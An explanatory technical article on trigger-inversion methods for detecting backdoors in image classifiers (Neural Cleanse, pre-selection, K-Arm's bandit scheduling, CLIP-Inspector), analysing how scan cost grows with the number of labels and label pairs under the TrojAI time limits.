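# Searching for backdoor triggers across many labels and label pairs in image classifiers

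## Why the search grows with the number of labels

Trigger inversion is a method for checking whether an image classifier contains a backdoor, meaning a hidden response that an attacker has trained into it. The defender picks one of the classifier's labels and uses optimisation to search for a small change, such as a patch of a few pixels, that makes the classifier give that label to almost any image. The change usually has to be large in a clean model, but if the model has a backdoor, a very small change is often enough for the label the attacker chose.

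The defender does not know which label the backdoor targets, so the optimisation has to run once for every label, and some backdoors require a run for every pair of labels. This takes little time for a handwritten digit classifier with ten labels. Face recognition models can have thousands of labels, and a full search can take days, or years if it has to cover pairs.

### Classifiers, backdoors and what the defender has

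An image classifier computes one score, called a logit, for each label and outputs the label with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Researchers use "label" and "class" almost interchangeably, and N is the number of labels.

Training an image classifier adjusts the weights of a neural network until its outputs match the correct labels on a large set of example images. The owner can measure its accuracy on test images, but that doesn't guarantee how it will behave on images nobody has tried. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), which began this line of work, defines a backdoor as a hidden pattern in the network that produces unexpected behaviour only when a specific trigger is present in the input. The trigger might be a white square in one corner of the image or a sticker on a traffic sign. The target label is the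 label that the backdoor makes the model output.

Someone who controls the training can install a backdoor without much difficulty. In the BadNets attack, the attacker stamps the trigger on some of the training images, changes their labels to the target label, and trains the network on the mixture. Wang and colleagues did this to a face recognition model covering 1,283 people, using a white 5 × 5 pixel square. The model assigned 97.20% of stamped images to the target label. Its accuracy on ordinary images was 97.50%, against 98.14% for a clean model with the same training set-up, so an accuracy test would have raised little suspicion.

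That backdoor was universal, meaning that its trigger works on images of every class. A label-specific backdoor works only on images of one or a few source labels. For example, a trigger might make the classifier label pictures of one employee as the company's director but have no effect on pictures of anyone else. Attackers can train this restriction into the network directly. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the makers of one large collection of test models did it. They also put the trigger on images from other classes and left those images correctly labeled, which taught the network to respond to the trigger only on the source class.

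Wang and colleagues assume the defender has the trained model, a set of correctly labelled clean images, and access to GPUs. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, require fewer than 20 clean images per class. Neither group assumes the defender has seen an image with the trigger on it. The defender needs the model's weights because the search uses gradients, which measure how each output would change if a given pixel changed slightly.

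### Inverting a trigger for one label

Wang and colleagues describe a trigger with two arrays. The pattern Δ holds colours, one for every pixel and colour channel. The mask m holds one number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and controls how far the pattern overwrites the original image x at that point:

$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1 - m_{i,j}) \cdot x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j} \cdot \Delta_{i,j,c}$$

Here i and j give the pixel's position and c its colour channel. Where the mask is 0, the image is unchanged; where it is 1, the pattern replaces the image; and values in between blend the two. A real sticker corresponds to a mask of zeros and ones, but intermediate values allow the optimiser to adjust the mask by small amounts.

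Write A(x, m, Δ) for the stamped image and f for the model. For a candidate target label y_t, the search then solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta} \; \ell\big(y_t,\, f(A(x, m, \Delta))\big) + \lambda \cdot |m| \qquad \text{for } x \in X$$

where X is the defender's set of clean images. The first term, ℓ, is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to y_t. It is near zero when the model is confident that the stamped image belongs to y_t. The second term is the L1 norm of the mask, the sum of all its entries, which comes to roughly the number of pixels that the trigger replaces. This sum is the trigger size. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms, and Wang and colleagues adjust it during the run so that more than 99% of the clean images end up with the label y_t.

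The procedure stamps a batch of clean images with the current mask and pattern, passes them through the model, computes the loss, and uses the gradient to improve the mask and pattern slightly. It repeats this until the trigger stops improving. The model's weights stay fixed.

A planted trigger already sends all or nearly all images to the attacker's label, so the smallest trigger that sends every image there cannot be much larger than the planted one, which the attacker has good reason to keep small. Other labels have no planted trigger, and forcing all images into one of them tends to take a larger change. Wang and colleagues therefore flag a label when its trigger is unusually small compared with those of the model's other labels. In their digit classifier, the planted square had a size of 16 and the search recovered a trigger of size 12.00. In a classifier of 65 public figures, the planted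 square had a size of 576 and the recovered trigger only 171.11. Recovering a trigger smaller than the planted one does not hurt detection.

The target label y_t is a constant in the formula, so each label gives a separate optimisation problem with its own mask and pattern. Neural Cleanse reuses nothing from one label to the next, and a model with N labels therefore needs N optimisations.

This scheme fails on label-specific backdoors because the search for each target label looks for a trigger that works on images of all classes. Suppose the planted trigger affects one source label in the 1,283-person model, and the defender has equally many images of everyone. The trigger would then flip fewer than one in a thousand of the images in X. To reach 99%, the optimiser has to find some other change that works on the rest, and that change will probably be about as large as the one for any clean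 label. Wang and colleagues therefore run the search for each source-target pair, with X holding only images of the source label. This worked when they tested it on a digit classifier with a backdoor for one pair.

Searching pairs is also enough when the trigger works on several source labels. A trigger that sends both cats and dogs to "lorry" still sends cats to "lorry" when the defender looks at cats alone. The defender therefore does not need to try every combination of source labels, the number of which grows exponentially with the number of labels.

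### A cost model

Shen and colleagues call each candidate optimisation an arm, a term from the mathematics of gambling machines. Each arm covers either a single target label or a single source-target pair, and K is the number of arms the search must choose among. They divide the work on an arm into rounds. A round is a short burst of optimisation that ends either in a valid trigger smaller than the previous one or in failure. In their implementation, a valid trigger must make the classifier assign the target label to at least 99% of the images, and a round fails if it has not found one after 10 passes over the images.

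If arm k receives R_k rounds and each of them takes time t_k, the whole search takes

$$T = \sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k \, t_k$$

When all arms take about the same number of rounds at about the same speed, this reduces to

$$T \approx K \cdot R \cdot t$$

that is, the number of arms, times rounds per arm, times time per round. Neural Cleanse does not divide its runs into rounds, so for it R · t is simply the time that one label takes from start to finish.

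Only K depends directly on the number of labels. With N labels, a search for universal backdoors has N arms, and a search for label-specific backdoors has N(N − 1), since each label can be the target for each of the others. Covering both takes N + N(N − 1) = N² arms. Doubling the number of labels therefore doubles the work for universal backdoors and roughly quadruples it for label-specific ones. The following table gives the counts for some datasets common in this literature.

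| Dataset | Labels, and arms for universal backdoors (N) | Arms for pairs, N(N − 1) | Arms for both, N² |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | 1,806 | 1,849 |
| PubFig (faces) | 65 | 4,160 | 4,225 |
| ImageNet (everyday objects and animals) | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 1,644,806 | 1,646,089 |
| VGG-Face | 2,622 | 6,872,262 | 6,874,884 |

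The increase from N labels to N(N − 1) ordered label pairs favours the attacker. To restrict a trigger to one source label, the attacker adds some extra training images with correct labels. The defender cannot know whether the attacker has done this, and so has N − 1 times as many candidates to search. Wang and colleagues noted in 2019 that an attacker might restrict a trigger in this way to avoid detection.

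### What a full search takes

Wang and colleagues timed their method on the YouTube Face model. Each of the 1,283 labels took 14.6 seconds on average, and the whole scan took 5.2 hours on one Nvidia Titan X GPU. They estimated that a full scan would take up to 17 days for more complicated models, including two backdoored versions of VGG-Face with 2,622 labels.

Most of the increase from hours to weeks comes from the time spent on each label rather than the number of labels. VGG-Face has about twice as many labels as YouTube Face, but its search takes 17 days, 78 times as long as the 5.2 hours for YouTube Face. That is about 560 seconds for each of its 2,622 labels, some 38 times the figure for the smaller model. In the cost model, K roughly doubled and R · t rose 38-fold. Much of the rise in time per label must come from the network and its images. The YouTube Face model has 8 layers and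 takes 55 × 47 pixel images, while VGG-Face has 16 layers and takes 224 × 224 pixel images. Models with many labels are often large in other respects too, and these factors multiply together.

Later timings on smaller label sets also show the total rising with both the number of labels and the time per label. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) lists processing times for Neural Cleanse of 2.32 seconds on MNIST, 74.84 on GTSRB and 249.69 on PubFig. Divided by the label counts in the table, these are about 0.2, 1.7 and 3.8 seconds per label. From MNIST to PubFig the total rises 108-fold, of which the label count accounts for a factor of 6.5 and the time per label for the rest. The same comparison includes a screening step that does not go through the classes one by one, and its time rises only from 0.14 to 0.53 seconds. That step examines individual input images, so it cannot replace a scan of the model,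 but its timings suggest how much of the growth comes from running a full optimisation for every class.

These timings do not cover source-target pairs. At 14.6 seconds per arm, searching all 1,644,806 pairs of the YouTube Face model would take about 24 million seconds, or 278 days, on the same GPU. For the VGG-Face models, multiplying 17 days by 2,621 gives about 122 years.

These two figures are illustrations, since a pair run uses only the images of one source label, and how much time that saves depends on what the run spends its time on. A run needs a certain number of gradient steps before a small trigger emerges, and having fewer images does not reduce that number in proportion. If the time for a run were proportional to the number of images in X, all the pair runs for one target label would together take as long as one universal run, and searching over pairs would take no longer than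 searching over labels. Wang and colleagues put the increase at a factor of N, which amounts to assuming that a pair run takes as long as a universal run. The actual increase for a given implementation is smaller. Even if a pair run took a tenth as long as a universal run, searching all pairs in the YouTube Face model would take four weeks.

The arms do not depend on each other, so a defender with 100 GPUs could run 100 at once and finish the 278 days of work in about three days. Wang and colleagues point out that this only divides the time by a constant, and that the total computation remains a burden for anyone short of resources. With thousands of labels, the added work would quickly cancel the speedup.

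*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) still searches for backdoors one candidate label at a time. It examines versions of CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with text descriptions of the possible labels. It looks for a faint change across the whole image, where Neural Cleanse looks for a patch, and limits each run to 32 optimisation steps over 1,000 images. The experiments, which include ImageNet, used a sample of 50 candidate labels that always contained the true target. This is reasonable for comparing detectors, but an auditor with no hint about the target couldn't be sure of drawing such a sample, and would need 20 times as many runs to cover a model with 1,000 labels.

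### The TrojAI time limit

A laboratory that examines a single important model might accept a scan of several days. A public competition made scan time a practical obstacle by setting a time limit for every submission.

TrojAI (Trojans in Artificial Intelligence) was a research programme of IARPA, an agency that funds research for the US intelligence community. IARPA announced it in 2019, began it in 2020 and extended it in 2022. The programme paid several teams to build detectors for backdoored models, which it called trojaned models. In the programme's assumed scenario, as Reese and colleagues describe it, an organisation buys or downloads a finished model and knows little or nothing about how somebody else trained it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) produced the test models, about half of them with backdoors, and kept the test sets secret. NIST ran the teams'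 detectors on its own machines and published the scores on a leaderboard that outside researchers could also enter.

The first four rounds, in 2020 and 2021, covered image classification. The images showed artificial traffic signs against street scenes, and the triggers included coloured polygons and filters that changed the colours of the whole image. The collection contained universal and label-specific backdoors, so a detector that covered only the N universal arms would have missed label-specific ones.

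Under NIST's published submission rules, the test server calls the detector once for each model, and the detector returns a probability that the model contains a backdoor. In the image rounds, the detector received the model file and a few example pictures per class. The server stops when the time for the whole test set runs out, and a missing answer counts as a probability of 0.5.

Shen and colleagues, who competed in all four rounds, report time limits of 24 hours for rounds 1 and 2 and 48 hours for rounds 3 and 4. Round 1 had 100 test models, which allowed 864 seconds per model. Round 2 had 144 models and rounds 3 and 4 had 288 each, which allowed 600 seconds per model in all three rounds. When round 3 opened, Kulp-McDowall (2020) announced in *Round 3 is Now Live!* a limit of 36 hours for the 288 models, or 450 seconds each. The organisers presumably raised it later to the 48 hours that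 Shen and colleagues report.

Ten minutes is very little time for an exhaustive search, which runs the full optimisation on every arm. Shen and colleagues mention a round 2 model with 23 classes. Covering both kinds of backdoor in it takes 23² = 529 arms, which leaves 1.1 seconds for each. Neural Cleanse could not finish that model in 15 hours, 90 times the limit, and it timed out on the competition server in every round. Even at the 14.6 seconds per label of the YouTube Face model, 600 seconds is enough for only 41 arms. That covers the universal backdoors of a model with 41 labels, or both kinds of backdoor in a model with six.

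To meet the programme's target, a detector had to get through most of the test set within the time limit. Detectors in these rounds competed on average cross-entropy between the predicted probability and the true answer, where lower is better, and the target was an average below 0.348. An answer of 0.5 scores 0.693 whatever the true answer is. A detector that answered perfectly for half the test set, then ran out of time and was scored at 0.5 for the rest, would have averaged 0.347 and barely met the target. Any realistic detector also makes mistakes on the models it finishes, so it would have needed to finish more than half.

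As the 23-class model shows, a few dozen labels are enough to make the search difficult when it includes label pairs and the time per model is fixed. An exhaustive search of an ImageNet model, with its thousand labels, takes days even if it covers only universal backdoors.

The main alternative to trigger inversion in the programme was weight analysis, which looks for statistical irregularities in a model's parameters without running any images through it. Reese and colleagues describe weight analysis as fast, but much less effective on large and complex models. They call trigger inversion "computationally intensive" but arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew.

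### Which factor each shortcut reduces

Pre-selection and bandit scheduling both shorten the search by reducing R, the rounds per arm, in K · R · t. Pre-selection optimises every label briefly and continues only with those whose triggers are smallest, which reduces R for the labels it drops. Bandit scheduling, the idea behind K-Arm, reduces R for most arms by deciding after each round which arm should get the next one, so an arm with a poor start can still receive more rounds later. Both methods begin with a little work on every arm, so their running time still grows with K, though much more slowly than that of a full search.

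Pre-screening reduces K by discarding labels or pairs before any optimisation, using statistics that take little compute, such as the model's logits on clean images. Joint optimisation over sources also reduces K by handling many source labels in one run, which can bring the number of searches for label-specific backdoors down from N(N − 1) towards N. The time per round, t, depends on the network, the batch size and the GPU. A defender can lower t with faster hardware or smaller batches, but this does not change the number of arms.

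## Stopping early and continuing with the most promising labels

Wang and colleagues proposed pre-selection in the Neural Cleanse paper for models with too many labels to search in full. They had noticed that the optimisation finds an approximate trigger in its first few iterations and then mostly fine-tunes it. If the approximate triggers already show which labels are suspicious, the defender can stop most of the runs early and finish only the few for those labels.

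### The procedure

On the YouTube Face model, with its 1,283 labels, the search goes as follows.

1. Advance the optimisation for every label by one iteration.
2. Rank the labels by the current size of their triggers, smallest first, and take the top 100.
3. Count how many of these labels were also in the top 100 after the previous iteration. Repeat from step 1 until this count has stayed above 50 for 10 iterations.
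4. Run the full optimisation for the final top 100.
5. Do the same for another 100 labels chosen at random, which give an estimate of how large the triggers of ordinary labels are.

The remaining labels get no further work. Two unrelated lists of 100 labels out of 1,283 would share about eight, so an overlap above 50 means the ranking has largely settled. The overlap levelled off at around 80 after the first 10 iterations, and most of the labels that still entered or left the list were near the bottom.

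The stopping rule compares each ranking only with the one before it, so the search stops when the top 100 is stable, whether or not it contains the target label.

### The test on the face model

Wang and colleagues ran the full and shortened searches on the backdoored YouTube Face model. They compared the results using an anomaly index, which measures how far a label's trigger size lies from the median, in units of the typical spread among labels. They flagged a label if its trigger was smaller than the median and its index was above 2.

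| | Full search | Pre-selection |
|---|---|---|
| Labels optimised in full | 1,283 | 200 |
| Time | 5.2 hours | 1.3 hours |
| Anomaly index of the target label | 3.91 | 3.92 |
| Clean labels flagged by mistake | 23 | 9 |

The target label's rank settled after about 12 iterations, slightly later than Wang and colleagues' stopping point of about 10. This did no harm, because the label only had to be in the top 100 when the search stopped. The shortened search also flagged fewer clean labels, perhaps partly because it cannot flag a label it has dropped.

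The brief phase took 35 minutes, or about 1.6 seconds per label instead of the 14.6 seconds for a full run. Finishing the 200 remaining labels took 44 minutes, or about 13 seconds each, which is roughly the rest of a full run. The two phases together took 75% less time than the full search.

Every label still needs 1.6 seconds in the brief phase, about a ninth of the full time per label, so this version of pre-selection can be at most about nine times as fast as the full search, however few labels it finishes. It also does little for label-specific backdoors, because at 1.6 seconds each, this model's 1.64 million source-target pairs would take about a month in the brief phase alone.

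The comparison covers one model with one universal backdoor. Wang and colleagues also used pre-selection on the two backdoored VGG-Face models and found the target label in both, but did not run the full search on them. Three successes in three attempts are weak evidence about how often the method fails, because a method that missed the target label a third of the time would still succeed three times in a row in about 30% of cases.

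### Target labels that start slowly

Shen and colleagues found TrojAI models for which pre-selection drops the target label. One is model 56 from round 2, which has 14 labels and a universal backdoor. With 600 seconds per model, they had time to continue with only the top 5 labels after 10 steps of optimisation. At that point the target label's trigger was much larger than those of most other labels, so pre-selection dropped the target label. Choosing 5 of the 14 labels at random would have kept it 36% of the time.

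The early ranking is unreliable because trigger size after a few steps depends on how quickly the optimiser makes progress, as well as on how small the trigger can eventually become. The optimiser has to find the position, shape and colour of a planted trigger from a starting point that may be far from all three, but a clean label may have a natural feature that is easy to find, such as the central symbol of a similar traffic sign. Shen and colleagues observed that clean labels can produce small triggers early on, but that these triggers shrink little after that.

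A small mask is also uninformative if the trigger doesn't work yet, because the optimiser can shrink the mask at any time by failing to flip some of the images. When Shen and colleagues tested pre-selection as a rival to their own method, they therefore optimised each label for at least 10 passes over the images, and for longer if it had not yet produced a valid trigger. This makes the mask sizes comparable, but it lengthens pre-selection for labels that are slow to produce a valid trigger.

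Shen and colleagues also plotted every label's trigger size by round for two other backdoored TrojAI models. In model 15, the target label has the smallest trigger after the first round, so pre-selection works. In model 18, the target label's trigger is very large after the first round and stays larger than many others until about round 5, so a defender who kept only the most promising labels after one round would discard it. K-Arm finds this backdoor because it can return to labels it passed over earlier. Reese and colleagues attribute this success to K-Arm's selecting labels by how fast their triggers shrink as well as by their current size.

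A round can take up to 10 passes over the images, so it is much longer than a step in the model 56 example. Waiting until round 5 in model 18 would therefore mean a long run for every label, and the defender could not know beforehand that the wait was necessary for this model.

### How often the target ranks first

To see how common slow starts are, Shen and colleagues ran K-Arm on 100 backdoored models drawn at random from the training set of each of the four TrojAI image rounds. After every K-Arm round, they recorded whether the true target label had the smallest trigger. After the warm-up, which gives every arm two rounds, it did in only 60–70% of the models. The share later rose to about 90% in all four sets, and in the remaining 10% or so the target never had the smallest trigger.

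The curve shows that the smallest early trigger belongs to the wrong label in about a third of backdoored models. Pre-selection can fail less often than this because it usually keeps several labels. A target ranked third after the warm-up would not be counted in the 60–70%, but it would survive a cut to the top five. The later part of the curve also depends on K-Arm's choices, since most arms get little optimization after the warm-up.

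Shen and colleagues give two reasons against a longer warm-up. The four sets of models level off after different numbers of rounds, so no single length suits them all. A 20-round warm-up would also require hundreds of passes over the images for every arm, which would use up most of the time that pre-selection was meant to save.

### The limit on detection

Let q be the probability that pre-selection keeps the target label, and d the probability that the full optimisation then exposes the backdoor. The detection rate is

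$$P(\text{detection}) = q \cdot d \le q$$

A better optimiser or more time for the labels kept can raise d, but neither affects q. If a defender continued only with the top-ranked label after the warm-up, q would be between 0.6 and 0.7 on the sampled TrojAI models, and even a perfect second phase would miss at least 30% of the backdoors. Shen and colleagues write in their appendix that pre-selection "will never succeed" if the target is not among the labels kept. The defender gets no warning that the target was dropped, because the labels kept are then all clean and their triggers look like those of a clean model.

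In Shen and colleagues' tests, pre-selection averaged 58% accuracy on the TrojAI training sets. The errors included false alarms as well as cases where pre-selection discarded the target label.

Keeping more labels raises q but requires more full runs, and the number the defender has to keep depends on the total. Suppose each clean arm has a 5% chance of showing a smaller trigger than the target at the time of the cut. In a 1,283-label model, about 64 clean labels would then rank ahead of the target on average, and a top 100 would usually include it. If the same 5% applied to the 1.64 million source-target pairs, about 82,000 would rank ahead, and a list of 100 would be almost useless. So the number of finalists has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of arms, or the early ranking has to become more accurate. Shen and colleagues likewise note that the problem gets worse with many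 classes and label-specific backdoors.

In their own comparison, they set pre-selection to keep 3 of the 5 labels in round 1 and the top 20% of labels or pairs in rounds 2 to 4. For ImageNet, they followed Wang and colleagues and kept 100 labels, a tenth of the total.

### Several smaller cuts

Pre-selection on the face model removes over 90% of the labels at once. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015) analyses Successive Halving, a more gradual method for choosing among many options with a limited budget. The algorithm does the same small amount of work on each option (or "arm"), discards the worse half, and repeats until one is left. Each stage gets an equal share of the total budget, so the work per remaining option roughly doubles with each stage.

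If a defender spent the same 79 minutes on the face model using Successive Halving instead of a single cut, the 1,283 labels would require 11 stages of about 7 minutes each. The first stage would allow a third of a second per label, a fifth of what each label gets before the cut in pre-selection, but the target would only need to be in the better half to survive. The fourth cut would leave about 80 labels, each of which would by then have had about 5 seconds, three times as much as before the single cut.

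Gradual elimination therefore gives a moderately slow label more time to improve. It might not help with a target like the one in model 18, whose trigger was very large after a whole round and could well fall in the worse half at the first cut. Successive Halving also doesn't bring back discarded arms, so the limit on detection still applies, with q now the probability of surviving every cut.

The 2015 paper also describes doubling the budget after each failed attempt when the necessary budget isn't known in advance. This is harder to apply to backdoors because a defender who finds no small trigger can't tell whether the budget was too small or the model is clean.

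### A short run for every label

In CLIP-Inspector, Jindal and colleagues give every candidate label the same 32 steps, a single pass over their unlabelled images in batches of 32. The method does not rank labels and drop some partway through, so it cannot discard the target label early. It can still miss a backdoor if 32 steps are too few to find a trigger that works.

Their detector is for versions of CLIP that somebody has adapted to a particular task by prompt tuning. In the kind of prompt tuning they study, CLIP's image and text encoders stay fixed, and a small added network adjusts the text descriptions of the labels to suit each image. The backdoor sits in this added network. For each candidate label c, the search looks for a change δ to the whole image, limited to 4 of the 255 brightness levels at any pixel, that minimises

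$$\mathcal{L}(\delta) = -\frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \Big[ l_c(x+\delta) - \max_{c' \ne c} l_{c'}(x+\delta) \Big]$$

Here D is the set of images and l_c is the logit for label c. The bracket is the logit margin, which is the candidate label's logit minus the highest logit among the other labels. The classifier assigns an image to label c exactly when this margin is positive, so the loss focuses on the one competing label that decides the outcome for each image. Jindal and colleagues argue that this speeds up convergence regardless of the number of classes.

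The choice of loss matters more when the search runs for only 32 steps. On models with the BadCLIP attack, which trains a faint trigger together with the added network, the margin loss recovered triggers for the target label that worked on 91% of images, averaged over four datasets. With the same number of steps, the recovered triggers worked on 81% of images with the cross-entropy loss that Neural Cleanse uses, and on 78% when the search maximised the candidate label's logit.

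After the run, the detector scores each label by how often its trigger works and how low the average loss is. It reports a backdoor if the highest score is at least two standard deviations above the mean for that model.

Jindal and colleagues tested 50 models, one clean and four backdoored for each of ten datasets. Each scan covered 50 candidate labels, or every label in the three datasets with fewer than 50 (10, 37 and 47). CLIP-Inspector classified 47 of the 50 models correctly. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, was 0.973. Jindal and colleagues' adapted version of Neural Cleanse reached 0.495, about the same as guessing, and Pixel Backdoor, a later trigger inversion method, reached 0.687. Both methods look for triggers that change few pixels, so they are poorly suited to finding triggers that faintly change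 the whole image.

CLIP-Inspector scanned 50 labels in less than an hour on an Nvidia A100 GPU, while Neural Cleanse took 6 hours and Pixel Backdoor took 8. Most of this difference is because CLIP-Inspector made one pass over the images for each label and the other two methods made five. At the same speed per label, scanning a model with 1,000 labels could take up to 20 hours. It might take longer, because the added network produces a different set of label descriptions for every image, so each step has more text to encode when there are more labels.

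### Whether 32 steps are enough

CLIP-Inspector seems to lose few detections, if any, by running for only one pass. Jindal and colleagues found that running it for longer made no significant difference. Its three errors were a false alarm on a clean model for aircraft types and two missed backdoors, one in a model for textures and one in a model for satellite images. The researchers attribute all three errors to datasets whose labels are hard for the model to distinguish.

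The satellite model supports this explanation. It contained a BadCLIP backdoor, and in a separate experiment with the standard settings, the trigger recovered for its target label worked on 99.6% of images. The 32 steps had been enough to find a working trigger, so the problem was probably that the scoring did not separate the target clearly enough from the other nine labels.

Cutting the budget further is riskier. With batches of 64 images, one pass takes only 16 steps, and the average success of the recovered triggers on the BadCLIP models fell from 95.3% to 88.5%. Nearly all of that drop came from UCF101, a dataset of human actions, where success fell from 83.7% to 18.7%. The average over the other nine datasets fell only from 96.6% to 96.2%. Half the budget was enough for most of the models but far too little for one. Similarly, a few targets in the TrojAI cases needed many more rounds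 than the rest. Jindal and colleagues report trigger success for this experiment, and a trigger that works on 18.7% of images might still stand out if the triggers for other labels hardly work at all.

An attacker who knows about the method can also make the trigger harder to find. Jindal and colleagues trained models to respond to the exact trigger and ignore slightly altered copies of it, which leaves a smaller region for the optimiser to find. The recovered triggers worked on 70% of images on average, and CLIP-Inspector still detected 8 of the 10 backdoors. This training also made the backdoor less reliable, reducing the real trigger's success rate from 99% to 64%.

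## How K-Arm schedules the search as a bandit problem

K-Arm, Shen and colleagues' method, treats the search as a multi-armed bandit problem, which involves repeatedly choosing between options of unknown value, called arms. K-Arm can therefore return to arms it has passed over.

### The bandit problem

A gambler faces a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", each with its own average payout, which the gambler doesn't know. If the gambler tries each machine once and then stays with the one that paid the most, a lucky first payout may have misled them. Continuing to play all the machines equally wastes most of the coins on poor ones. A website choosing which of several advertisements to show each visitor has the same problem.

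The epsilon-greedy rule is one of the simplest solutions. Before each play, the gambler draws a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below a fixed threshold ε, the gambler plays a random machine. Otherwise, the gambler plays the machine with the best record so far. With ε = 0.1, about one play in ten is random. Some of these random plays go to worse machines, but they give a good machine with an unlucky start more chances.

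In the backdoor search, each arm is a label or label pair. Pulling an arm means running one round of trigger optimisation on it, and the reward is a smaller trigger. An arm is promising if its trigger is already small or has been shrinking fast.

The slot machine comparison is loose. A machine's average payout stays the same however often the gambler plays it, but a trigger shrinks less and less as it nears its minimum size. The gambler also wants the largest total payout, while the defender needs only one very small trigger and gains nothing by shrinking the triggers of clean labels. Guarantees proved for the standard bandit problem therefore don't automatically hold for a backdoor search.

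The defender can pause an arm and resume it later without losing progress if the program saves the arm's mask and pattern. For a 224 × 224 pixel image, these take about 0.8 megabytes per arm. That is negligible for a few dozen labels, but the 999,000 label pairs of an ImageNet model would need about 800 gigabytes.

### One round of optimisation

K-Arm is one of several methods built on Neural Cleanse's mask and pattern, according to *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022). A round succeeds as soon as the optimiser finds a smaller valid trigger. If it finds none within 10 epochs (passes over the images), the round fails and the arm keeps its old trigger.

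A round counts as successful if it shrinks the trigger at all, even by a fraction of a pixel, so the number of successful rounds is a poor measure of an arm's progress. The scheduler should account for how much the trigger has shrunk and how long that took. An arm that is easy to improve may finish a round in one or two epochs, while an arm that is stuck uses all 10, so the least productive rounds tend to take the longest.

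### Choosing the next arm

The whole search goes as follows.

1. Run two rounds on every arm. This is the warm-up.
2. Draw a random number between 0 and 1.
3. If the number is below 0.3, pick one of the K arms at random. Otherwise, pick the arm with the highest score.
4. Run one round on that arm and update its score.
5. Repeat from step 2 until one of the triggers is small enough or the time runs out.

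Shen and colleagues count a trigger as small enough to end the scan if its size is below 300 for TrojAI models or 350 for ImageNet models. A clean model should have no trigger that small, so its scan runs until the time limit, while the scan of a backdoored model can finish much sooner.

The warm-up takes 2K rounds regardless of the scores. When there are very many arms, it accounts for most of the computation, so K-Arm first removes some arms in a pre-screening step.

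### The score

The score of arm k combines the speed at which its trigger has shrunk with its current size:

$$S_k = \frac{|m_k^{\text{first}}| - |m_k|}{\text{time}_k} + \frac{\beta}{|m_k|}$$

Here |m_k| is the current trigger size, |m_k^first| is the size of the arm's first valid trigger, and time_k is the total time spent on the arm so far. The constant β is 100,000.

The first fraction is the shrink rate, in pixels per unit of time. The second is a size bonus. A trigger of size 5,000 gets a bonus of 20, one of size 1,000 gets 100, and one of size 300 gets 333. Early in the search most triggers are large and the bonuses are small, so the shrink rate has more influence. Later the shrink rate falls for every arm, including the true target, and the scheduler increasingly favours the smallest triggers.

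Shen and colleagues print the numerator of the shrink rate as the current size minus the first size. This is negative whenever a trigger has shrunk, so it would lower the score of an arm that makes progress. But they explain that a label is promising if its trigger keeps getting smaller, so the formula above reverses the subtraction. The README in OpenI's *K Arm*, a copy of the released code on a code-hosting platform, describes β as a coefficient in the scheduler's objective function but doesn't give the formula, so it doesn't show which sign the released program uses.

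The sign can change which arm gets the next round. Suppose one arm's trigger shrinks from 5,000 to 2,000 in 20 seconds, and another's from 1,000 to 800 in the same time. With the sign implied by the explanation, the first arm scores 150 + 50 = 200 and the second 10 + 125 = 135, so the first gets the next round. With the printed sign, the scores are −100 and 115, so the second does. The sign matters less late in the search, when the size bonus is much larger than the shrink rate.

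### An example with four labels

Suppose a model has four labels and a universal backdoor with label 4 as its target. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every round take 10 seconds. After two rounds on each arm, the search might look like this:

| | Label 1 | Label 2 | Label 3 | Label 4 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First valid trigger | 1,000 | 1,450 | 1,200 | 2,600 |
| Trigger after warm-up | 800 | 1,250 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
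| Shrink rate | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Size bonus | 125 | 80 | 100 | 50 |
| Score | 135 | 90 | 110 | 80 |

Label 4 has by far the largest trigger, and pre-selection would drop it even if it kept three of the four labels. K-Arm might continue like this:

| Round after warm-up | Reason for the choice | Label | Trigger size | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Highest score | 1 | 800 → 760 | 140 |
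| 2 | Highest score | 1 | 760 (round fails) | 138 |
| 3 | Random | 4 | 2,000 → 1,000 | 153 |
| 4 | Highest score | 4 | 1,000 → 500 | 253 |
| 5 | Highest score | 4 | 500 → 280 | 404 |

The search stops after round 5 because label 4's trigger is now smaller than 300. Including the warm-up, it has taken 13 rounds. Giving every label the five rounds that label 4 needed would have taken 20, so the saving is modest with only four labels.

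Label 1 is stuck after its first extra round, but its score barely falls because its size bonus stays at about 132. If the scheduler always chose the highest score, it would pick label 1 in every later round and never return to label 4. The score alone therefore doesn't guarantee that the target is eventually selected once the other optimisations get stuck, as Shen and colleagues write it is. In this example, the scheduler returns to the target only through a random choice.

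That random choice came early, since label 4 has a 0.3 × 1/4 = 7.5% chance of being picked at random in each round and so waits about 13 rounds on average. The wait grows in proportion to the number of arms. A label can be chosen sooner if its trigger shrinks sharply early on. If label 4's trigger had shrunk from 5,000 to 2,000 during the warm-up, its score would have been 200 and the scheduler would have chosen it immediately.

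### How much β and ε matter

Shen and colleagues tested five values of β, from 100 to 1,000,000, on 40 models from TrojAI round 2, half of them with backdoors. Accuracy and scan time were stable across these values, though with a small β the scheduler sometimes got stuck on a few labels that looked promising, and scans took slightly longer.

At the low end of this range, β = 100, a trigger of size 300 gets a bonus of only 0.33, so nearly every choice depends on the shrink rate. At the high end, β = 1,000,000, the bonus is 3,333 and the scheduler nearly always picks the smallest trigger. If both extremes work about equally well, the exact form of the score can't matter much for these models.

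With the printed sign, the scheduler at β = 100 would spend most of its non-random rounds on arms that had stopped shrinking, and the scans would probably take much longer. Shen and colleagues report only a slight increase, which is indirect evidence that the program rewards shrinking.

They also tried ten values of ε between 0.1 and 0.5. Larger values slowed the scans because the scheduler spent more rounds on random labels. The range doesn't include zero, so the experiment can't show how many backdoors K-Arm would miss without random choices.

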